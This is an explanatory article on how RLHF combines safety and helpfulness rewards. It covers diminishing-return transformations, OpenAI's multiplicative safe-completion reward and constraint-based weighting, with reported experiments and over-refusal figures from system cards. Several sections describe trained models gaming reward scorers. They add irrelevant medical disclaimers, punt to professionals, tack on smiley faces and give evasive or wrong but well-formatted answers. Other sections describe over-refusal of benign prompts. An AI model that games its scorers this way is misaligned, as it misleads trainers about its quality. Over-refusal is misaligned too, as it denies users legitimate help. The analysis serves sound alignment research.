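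They also trained a model to plan routes for a car, with fixed weights on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction, and making comfortable progress. The starting model scored 0.651 out of 1 on difficult real-world scenes.

| Fixed weights | Added first | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Chosen from the starting model's weaknesses | 0.463 | 0.623 |

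Choosing the reward weights carefully raised the score by 0.13 when the researchers normalised the rewards before adding them, but by only 0.02 when they added them first. Every model trained with fixed weights still drove worse than the model it started from. Only the models trained with reward weights that changed during training improved on the starting model, scoring 0.743 when the researchers added first and 0.774 when they normalised first.

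*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to chatbot safety. It trains models to describe an image before answering a question about it, and normalises three rewards separately, for the format, the description and the answer. Average safety scores rose by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four models, while performance on ordinary visual tasks stayed about the same or improved. Those gains come from the whole method, including the added step of describing the image. The answer reward also combined helpfulness and harm into a single score before any normalisation, so the experiment did not test normalising safety and helpfulness separately.

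## What changes when each reward has diminishing returns?

Multiplying a reward by a coefficient gives every point the same value. A developer can instead transform the reward so that a point counts for a lot when an answer is poor and for little once it is good enough. The balance between safety and helpfulness then varies from answer to answer, even though the weights stay fixed.

### What goes wrong in a plain sum

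When a developer adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on using checklists as rewards, calls this compensation, where an answer that misses a critical item can make up the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. In safety training, harmlessness is often easier to achieve than helpfulness.

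A plain sum of the rewards also increases when an already safe answer gets a higher safety score. For example, a disclaimer might raise the safety score of a harmless list of hot dog toppings by a point. That point adds as much to the sum as one that separates a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

Above a certain point, higher safety scores may do little to make answers safer. For *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt from a seven-billion-parameter model, scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes the same test with another model and scorer. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged safe rose steeply up to a threshold and then levelled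 off at about 90%. Both papers use the result to justify applying a safety threshold while a model writes its answer, but it is also a reason to flatten the reward at high scores during training.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive a particular curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $x$ is one answer's lead in points over another. They call an answer "good" on some property if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. If the reference scores $r_{\text{ref}}$, an answer that scores $r$ is good with probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$.

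The goal is a policy that writes what the starting model would write if it kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, this policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y)$. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy for any reward $u$ has probabilities proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)}$. The two match when $e^{u}$ equals the probability of being good, so the reward should be

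$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

The slope of this curve shows how much an extra point of the original score is worth:

$$\frac{du}{dr} = 1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the probability that the judge would still prefer the reference answer.

| Points above the reference | Transformed reward $u$ | Value of an extra point (slope) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.73 |
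| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Far below the reference, the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the original, but above the reference its slope soon approaches zero. If an answer is three points above the safety reference and one point below the helpfulness reference, a small gain in helpfulness raises the combined reward about 15 times as much as an equal gain in safety.

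Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers that a judge would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. The answers' raw scores differ by about 2.3 points, so training on the raw score multiplies the relative probability of the slightly better answer by $e^{2.3}$, or about 10. After the transformation, the factor is $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between the answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

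Those factors assume a KL penalty of strength $\lambda = 1$. For other strengths, the factors under the best policy are raised to the power $1/\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ they become about 11 billion and 1.09. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the value Kim and Kumar used, the best policy would favour the better answer by a factor of about 8,500 even with the transformed reward. Diminishing returns therefore make small differences unimportant only if the KL penalty is strong enough.

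### Adding transformed rewards

For several properties, Wang and colleagues transform each reward and add the results. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every property. (OpenAI's Yuan and colleagues multiply their safety and helpfulness scores directly.)

In the second example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, while another beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% of the time on the other. The table also includes two invented answers to a harmless question.

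| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of raw scores | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |
| Full answer (invented) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3.58 | 0.72 |
| Refusal (invented) | 0.05 | 0.999 | 3.96 | 0.05 |

The balanced and lopsided answers have the same raw score, but the transformation favours the balanced one by about 1.8 to 1. For the invented pair, the raw sum favours the refusal by about 1.5 to 1 and the transformed sum favours the full answer by about 14 to 1, which shows how the transformation could prevent a collapse. If the question were harmful and the full answer had only a 0.1% chance of counting as harmless, the refusal would still win after the transformation.

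Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if, for a given prompt and answer, whether a judge finds the answer helpful is independent of whether the judge finds it harmless. This could fail if a judge who misreads an innocent question as dangerous marks the answer down on both counts. The paper's own example holds without this assumption, because the balanced answer has at least an 80% chance of being good on both properties and the lopsided one has at most 45%, however the judgements are related. The assumption matters more for middling answers. If an answer has a 60% chance of being good on each property, its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

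### Choosing the reference

The reference sets the standard for "good enough". If it is too low, the reward flattens before the policy has learned much. If it is too high, almost every answer falls on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has almost no effect.

When Wang and colleagues trained on harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal would set far too low a standard for helpfulness, so when they trained on helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the answers' scores as the reference.

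They chose different references when they combined the two rewards. In one experiment they used the starting model's median score for both. For reinforcement learning they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, because the best plain weighted sum in that setting had put 60% of the weight on helpfulness. A higher reference keeps the slope steep up to a higher score, so it has much the same effect as a larger coefficient. The developer still has to choose the reference, and here that choice relied on a search over fixed weights.

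### What the log-sigmoid experiments found

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using reward models with 220 million parameters and human comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. They scored the answers with a larger reward model that was not used in training. An answer counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

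The transformed sum won more often than the best plain sums at every distance from the starting model. It also won when the researchers skipped training and picked the answer with the highest total reward from up to 191 samples. This method leaves little chance to exploit a reward model, so most of the gain there probably came from favouring balanced answers. The gain was even larger for policies that moved far from the starting model, because the plain sum had begun to reward answers that exploited the reward models.

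One of those tricks was to tell the user to consult a professional. When the researchers trained on the raw harmlessness reward alone, the policy gave increasingly similar replies to different questions, and the dominant theme was "you should talk to" a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Bai and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2022. The transformation reduced it substantially. With the plain sum of both rewards, the policy reached very high harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, then exploited the helpfulness scorer more to make up the loss.

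Both parts of the transformation seem necessary. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without adding diminishing returns changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Adding diminishing returns centered on a fixed score of zero, instead of the reference score, did worse than using the raw reward.

These results support the method but don't show that it can replace other counterweights. The combined runs used prompts only from the helpfulness data, an extreme version of the prompt mix that Bai and colleagues had used. The plain sum had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair. But Wang and colleagues also suggest that their method avoids the need to adjust the prompt mix, which runs without harmlessness prompts can't show. The researchers measured win rates rather than refusals.

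### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe how much satisfaction people get from a good such as bread: more is always better, but each extra loaf adds less, and the first crumbs matter enormously to someone who is starving. Their Inada Reward Transformation applies a similar idea to a reward $r$:

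$$\text{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau, \\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score. Below it, the penalty slope $b$ sets how much each missing point lowers the transformed reward. Above it, the curvature $\gamma$ sets how quickly further gains lose value. When $\gamma = 1$, the upper line of the formula becomes $\log(r - \tau + 1)$. When $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the formula only subtracts $\tau$ from the reward.

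At $\gamma = 1$, the Inada curve has a slope of 0.25 for an answer three points above the threshold, compared with 0.05 for the log-sigmoid. The Inada curve flattens more slowly and never reaches a ceiling. It also uses one threshold for every prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues use a different reference for each. They argue that a fixed threshold has no clear meaning, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows all the scores for one prompt to shift up or down together. A threshold of zero could be strict for one question and lenient for another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider their tuned threshold more principled and easier to scale, but they compared their method with a plain sum, not with the log-sigmoid.

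They trained Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The reward was the helpfulness score plus the transformed harmlessness score, with $b = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 0$. The baseline model's reward was the sum of the two untransformed scores. A larger Gemma model compared the two models' answers. Leaving out ties, it judged the answers from the model trained with the transformed score more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so that model won about a third of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about a ninth.

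### Medical disclaimers on questions about food

The sample answers show how a policy can game a harmlessness reward without refusing anything. When asked for hot dog toppings besides ketchup and mustard, the model trained on the plain sum of the rewards offered pleasantries, named no toppings, and said, "I am an AI language model and I am not a doctor." It added that it could not diagnose or treat medical conditions. It answered a remark about food as part of culture with a similar disclaimer, partly in capital letters, and gave another when asked about testing a surge protector. The model also added smiley faces and "I hope this helps!" throughout its answers, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues interpret as an attempt to raise the helpfulness score.

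The transformed model suggested onions, garlic powder, mushrooms and tomatoes. Its answers were generally more useful, though not always right. For example, it gave the name of Suzanne Somers's character in *Three's Company* as Cindy instead of Chrissy.

The transformation could discourage disclaimers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a disclaimer adds two points of harmlessness and removes one point of helpfulness. Under the plain sum, it always raises the total by one point. If the answer is already three points above the threshold, the transformed gain is only $\log 6 - \log 4 \approx 0.41$, so the disclaimer lowers the total by 0.59 points. If the answer is two points below the threshold, the transformed gain is four points and the total rises by three, so the disclaimer is still worth adding when the safety score indicates a real problem.

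### A puzzling ablation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran an ablation, removing the steeper penalty and the curvature one at a time to find out what each does. Each win rate compares a model with the plain-sum baseline and excludes ties.

| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and curvature | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
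| Curvature only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Penalty only | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

With diminishing returns alone, the model lost 93% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. The researchers read its answers and found very pronounced "punting", or evasion. Diminishing returns on the safety reward were supposed to prevent this collapse, but they didn't. The penalty alone did better than the full method on helpfulness and somewhat worse on harmlessness, so diminishing returns added little to the penalty.

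The paper attributes the main effect to the penalty, which strongly discourages very harmful answers, and says that curvature merely limits the focus on any one reward. This could explain the difference in harmlessness, but not why a model would become evasive when a developer removes an extra penalty for harm, since a weaker penalty ought to make refusing less attractive.

The formula makes this result more surprising, because a point of harmlessness is never worth more in the curvature-only version than in the plain sum. The difference in safety reward between two answers can shrink but can't grow, so if the plain sum ranks the more helpful answer first, the curved version must too. The curvature therefore gives the policy no new reason to prefer evasive answers, provided the reward models score those answers as safer but less helpful. With less to gain from safety, the policy may have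 learned to exploit the helpfulness reward model more, and that model may have scored friendly evasions highly. The training run may also have gone wrong.

The full parameter search gives some support to the second possibility. The table shows helpfulness win rates on the validation prompts.

| Harmlessness reward | $\tau=-10$ | $\tau=-1$ | $\tau=0$ | $\tau=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ($b=1$, $\gamma=0$) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
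| Curvature only ($b=1$, $\gamma=1$) | 0.35 | 0.51 | **0.07** | 0.60 |
| Penalty only ($b=2$, $\gamma=0$) | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Both ($b=2$, $\gamma=1$) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 | **0.09** |

In the first row, the thresholds only subtract a constant from every score, so all four settings have the same best policy. Their helpfulness win rates still range from 0.50 to 0.65, and their harmlessness win rates from 0.48 to 0.68. Training alone can therefore produce differences of 15 or 20 points, and it may also explain the gap between 0.52 and 0.60 in the ablation.

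A win rate of 0.07 is well outside that range. But curvature alone caused no such collapse at a threshold of −1 or 5, while the full method collapsed at a threshold of 5. That second collapse may have happened because the penalty doubles the weight on safety if most answers score below 5 for harmlessness. A penalty slope of 3 should then have been worse, but at the same threshold it gave helpfulness win rates of 0.53 without curvature and 0.55 with it. Repeated runs of each setting would show whether curvature causes evasion or whether training on these rewards is unstable.

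The experiment also transformed only one reward at a time. When both have diminishing returns, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, an extra point of helpfulness increases the total reward most when the answer is unhelpful. The ablation kept the helpfulness reward linear, so it doesn't test whether this protects against unhelpful answers.

### Tests on larger models

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the log-sigmoid against other curves on Gemma2-2B, using only helpfulness data and PPO. After training on the raw reward, the model's length-adjusted win rate against its starting point was just 0.1%. The log-sigmoid raised this to 47.6%, slightly below the 50% that would mean no change. A plain sigmoid of the centred reward, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, reached 70.8%.

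Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have both an upper and a lower limit, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. But a lower limit has a disadvantage for a safety reward. Five points below the reference, the log-sigmoid keeps nearly its full slope, while the plain sigmoid has a slope of less than 0.01, so improving a terrible answer to a merely bad one would barely raise the plain sigmoid's reward.

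The plain sigmoid also helped larger models. The win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed during training with the raw reward but not with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its lack of a second network that large rewards can destabilise. GRPO's rescaling may also undo some of the flattening. Three equally helpful answers that score 4, 5 and 6 points above a safety reference have transformed rewards within 0.02 of one another, but GRPO would still give them advantages of about −1.1, +0.3 and +0.8.

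In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained the largest model in these experiments, with 30 billion parameters, on checklists of criteria with diminishing returns on each. The model's average score on writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following tests rose by 5.2 points. The system also included a veto for critical failures and a checklist of known tricks, so the gain is only weak evidence about the effect of diminishing returns.

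A fixed curve can also fit the scores badly. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that one judge model's scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria differed by about 22 points on average, far enough apart for a sigmoid to push most of them to nearly 0 or 1. They instead cap each criterion's contribution at limits taken from the current group of answers. However, the sigmoid did little harm in their ranking test, where it ordered 74.6% of groups perfectly, compared with 75.3% for the raw scores.

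Diminishing returns can also apply to a whole training run. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, format and length, but none for safety. When the rewards had equal weights, the total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 in five training steps while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because short, neatly formatted wrong answers were easy to produce. To fix this, they lowered the weight on rewards that had levelled off near their maximum and raised it on those that lagged. Compared with fixed weights, this method raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 37.5% to 60.7% but lowered its format score from 94.4 to 70.2.

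Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a method from Apple, go further and give most of the weight to whichever reward is lowest. They normalise each of $M$ rewards within the group, as Liu and colleagues do, but replace the average of the normalised scores $Z_j$ with a soft minimum:

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right).$$

An answer with normalised scores of +1 and −1 has the same average as one with two zeros, but at $k = 2$ the soft minimum is −0.66 for the first and 0 for the second.

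The experiments used Qwen2.5 models trained on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each, and each run was repeated five times. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the mean best score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was 0.254 when the criteria were combined with a soft minimum and 0.207 when they were averaged. By the end of training, these scores had fallen to 0.217 and 0.042. Using one overall grade from a judge gave a best score of 0.242, close to that of the soft minimum, but the score fell to 0.143 by the end.

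With the soft minimum, results are again sensitive to a coefficient, $k$. In single runs on a seven-billion-parameter model, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2.0 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 gave zero. The soft minimum can also amplify the errors of a bad scorer. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's judgements with random ones, its weight rose to 1.2 times an equal share, and to 2.1 times when they used the strict minimum. A safety scorer that wrongly marks down every answer containing the word "kill" could gain influence in the same way on the harmless questions where it is wrong.

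## What changes when safety and helpfulness are multiplied instead of added?

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which multiplies an answer's helpfulness and safety scores, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It replaced refusal training, which teaches a model to judge from the request whether to comply in full or refuse. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that refusal training can be brittle, using two versions of a question about igniting a pyrogen. o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, answered one version in full, with a circuit calculation and a list of parts. It refused outright to answer the other, which asked for the same information but opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". That wording made the user sound more dangerous, but the information was equally dangerous in both cases. Safe-completion training therefore scores the answer instead of classifying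 the request.

### Three kinds of reply

The model first learns from examples. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with a written policy on which outputs are safe. OpenAI shows a reasoning model the prompt together with the policy and records its reasoning and answer. A judge model that also has the policy filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone, so it has to recall the policy.

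OpenAI had used the same procedure for o1 and o3, where the examples taught a choice between complying and refusing. Safe-completion examples teach three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it;
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a short reason and some constructive alternatives, when the model can't safely meet even part of the request.

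OpenAI also loosened its rules on illicit wrongdoing. The old policy called for a refusal whenever a prompt came too close to seeking advice or instructions. Under the new one, refusal depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods, for example.

### The product reward

Reinforcement learning then refines these habits. Two reward models score each answer to a safety-related prompt, and the answer earns

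$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. The table gives invented scores for four replies to the pyrogen question and compares the product with two weighted sums.

| Reply | $s$ | $h$ | $s + h$ | $s + 3h$ | $h \cdot s$ |
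|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Safety standards and a vendor checklist | 1.0 | 0.6 | **1.6** | 2.8 | **0.60** |
| Rough figures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Exact figures | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **3.0** | 0.00 |

The checklist gets the highest reward under both the product and the equal-weight sum. With a helpfulness weight of 3, the exact figures get the highest reward under the sum, because their usefulness makes up for a safety score of zero. Multiplying helpfulness by a weight doesn't change the ranking under the product, because tripling every helpfulness score triples every reward.

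Taking derivatives shows how much a small improvement is worth:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial h} = s, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial s} = h.$$

A gain in helpfulness is multiplied by $s$, so an extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.1 to the reward for a perfectly safe answer and nothing to the reward for the answer with the exact figures. A gain in safety is multiplied by $h$. If an answer has a helpfulness of only 0.1, an extra 0.1 of safety adds 0.01, so the policy has little reason to make an empty answer even more cautious.

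Multiplying also helps when every sampled answer is unsafe. Adding the scores would reinforce the most helpful of these answers, which may well be the most dangerous. If their safety scores are all zero, multiplying gives them all a reward of zero, so training favours none of them.

Multiplying the scores discourages over-refusal, as the football question from earlier shows. With the same invented scores, the refusal gets a reward of 0.05, the bland answer 0.29 and the full answer 0.81. If the safety scorer gave the full answer only 0.60, as in the medication example, that answer would still have the highest reward, at 0.54. A plain sum needed a much larger helpfulness weight to get the same result.

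This tolerance for imperfect safety scores is a drawback when the scores are right. In the pyrogen table, the equal-weight sum ranks the rough figures below the bare refusal, but the product ranks them above it. A developer who wants the refusal to rank higher could use $h \cdot s^k$ instead. At $k = 3$, the rough figures would score about 0.06, less than the refusal. Taking logarithms gives $\log h + k \log s$, which is similar to the summed log-scores in the previous section, with $k$ as the weight on safety. The plain product sets $k$ to 1, so it still involves a choice about how much safety counts. The developer makes another such choice when deciding how far the safety score should fall for a minor violation.

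The reward also can't fall below 0, which can encourage risky answers. Suppose a full answer has a 70% chance of being accepted by the scorer and earning 1, and a 30% chance of being rejected and earning 0. Its average reward is 0.7, which is higher than that of a partial answer that reliably earns 0.6. The hybrid reward in the Qwen3Guard experiment discouraged such risks much more strongly, because an unsafe reply earned −10 or less.

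### Why a refusal has to count as help

In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of the shop with earbuds in their bag. No safe reply does what this user wants. If $h$ measured only how well a reply did the task, a correct refusal would score 0 for helpfulness and full instructions would score 0 for safety. Multiplying the scores would give both replies a reward of 0, so training would not favor the refusal over the instructions.

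OpenAI's helpfulness model therefore gives a single score, which is high if the reply is either directly or indirectly helpful. Direct helpfulness is how fully the reply does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being, through relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. In the earbuds example, the approved reply declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair. The scores below are invented.

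| Reply | $s$ | $h$, direct only | Reward | $h$, direct or indirect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and a lawful option | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.5 | **0.50** |
| A few hints about avoiding staff | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.08** | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Full instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

If only direct help is rewarded, the reply that reveals a little harmful information earns the highest reward. Rewarding indirect help as well gives the policy a better target. It also reverses part of OpenAI's earlier Rule-Based Rewards, which penalised anything beyond a brief refusal of a criminal request.

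*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes safe-completions as part of a growing line of work on more informative safe replies. It shares that aim, but its own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and is meant to make the reply more explanatory and constructive.

Indirect help needs careful scoring. If safety advice got high helpfulness scores on a harmless question, the policy could score nearly as well with general warnings as with an answer, and the product of the safety and helpfulness scores would then reward bland answers.

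### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. Each model then wrote four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit activity.

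A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (requests that look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose). It also judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy and graded the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

The safe-completion model was safer than the other model on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. It scored a little higher on helpfulness for benign and dual-use prompts and more than a full point higher for malicious ones.

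Much of that last gain follows from the grading scale, which gives a hard refusal 1, safety advice 2, and a useful alternative 3. A model therefore gains a point or two when it replaces a hard refusal with advice or an alternative, and OpenAI had rewarded it for doing so. The gain on benign prompts is better evidence about over-refusal, but it was small, and the paper gives no refusal rates.

Averaging helpfulness over only the safe answers can also mislead. Suppose one model refuses all 100 malicious prompts and averages 1 point for helpfulness. Another gives dangerous instructions for 50 and good alternatives, worth 3 points each, for the other 50. The second model averages 3 because its dangerous answers are excluded. The two real models had similar safety rates on malicious prompts, so this effect probably explains little of the helpfulness gain on those prompts. The share of all answers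 that were both safe and useful would have been a better measure.

A separate grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated how harmful the unsafe answers were. A smaller share of the safe-completion model's failures were of moderate or high severity. Such failures also made up a smaller share of all answers, so the improvement wasn't just the result of adding mild failures to the same number of serious ones. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures on malicious illicit prompts were probably mild.

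They also tested both models on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of which only looked dangerous. The models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions. For 2,000 of the prompts about illicit activity, three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them and without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe or borderline safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They also preferred the safe-completion model when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together, which partly makes up for the problem with the averages.

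The safety difference is less certain than the helpfulness one. The reviewers' average safety rating rose from 2.51 to 2.57 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the rise in the average, but its standard errors are so small that the analysis must have counted several ratings of the same answer as independent evidence. Correcting for this would weaken the evidence, though the result would probably still favour safe completions.

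This is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but it can't show how much the multiplication contributed. The refusal-trained model imitated different examples and was rewarded for refusing correctly, with no score for indirect help. Its safety policy may also have differed, since Yuan and colleagues don't say whether it learned the old or new policy on illicit wrongdoing. To isolate the effect of multiplication, they would have had to train another model with the safe-completion model's examples and two scorers, but add the scores.

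### o3 and GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so this comparison is better evidence of what users received than of the training method's effect.

GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. It was safer by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe or borderline safe, against 85% for o3, and preferred its answers for helpfulness by 56% to 32%. They rated its answers clearly unsafe half as often as o3's.

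GPT-5 was also safer and more helpful than o3 on the biology prompts. When it gave an unsafe answer, the harm was moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. The gains were mostly larger than in the controlled comparison. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method suits stronger models, but GPT-5's other improvements could explain the larger gains equally well.

### OpenAI's models since GPT-5

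OpenAI has kept the name and the general approach. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of its predecessors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts its main safety tests under the heading "Safe Completions", and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) uses the same heading.

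The Astra card's description of training mentions reinforcement learning but gives no reward formula, so the term "safe completion" doesn't show that OpenAI still multiplies the two scores. The card's main measure, the "safe completion rate", is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A bare refusal would count as safe by this measure, although the multiplied reward was designed to discourage bare refusals.

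The cards do report over-refusal in biology. The table combines percentages from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card, which give identical scores for the two models that appear in both, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Safe on severe prompts | Safe on dual-use prompts | Over-refusal on benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 30.4 |
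| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3 | 91.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8 | 97.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless biology prompts. If OpenAI trained both models by multiplying the safety and helpfulness rewards, multiplication did not prevent the usual trade-off. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.4 but almost never over-refused. OpenAI had trained it on additional data covering both unsafe answers and needless refusals in areas where earlier models were weak. The choice of training prompts may therefore have mattered as much as how the rewards were combined.

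GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on all three measures, so the trade-off isn't fixed. OpenAI reports that across its wider tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. Biology was a partial exception, because over-refusal rose slightly.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found a larger rise when it tested Astra with additional safeguards. This version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio counts a reply with no real substance as a refusal, so its test can detect some bland answers that a count of explicit refusals would miss.

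## Can training set the weight itself, by treating safety as a constraint?

A developer who adds or multiplies two scores has to decide beforehand how much safety counts against helpfulness. The alternative is to decide how safe the model must be and let training find the weight that gets it there. The goal is then the most helpful policy whose average cost stays at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d.$$

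As before, $h$ is helpfulness and $c$ is cost. Both averages run over the training prompts and the policy's own answers.

Unlike a weighted sum, the constraint doesn't reward the policy for lowering its average cost once that cost meets the limit. As long as ordinary helpful answers can meet the limit, the policy therefore loses reward by adding a disclaimer that makes a harmless answer slightly safer but slightly less useful.

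### How the multiplier finds the weight

Reinforcement learning can only raise a reward, so it needs a way to turn the limit into one. The usual method is much older than language models and uses the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}[h] - \mu\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d), \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

Training changes the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$ and changes the Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ to lower it. When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger $\mu$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so the penalty for harm grows for as long as the cost stays above the limit. When the average cost is below the limit, a smaller $\mu$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so the penalty shrinks, possibly to zero.

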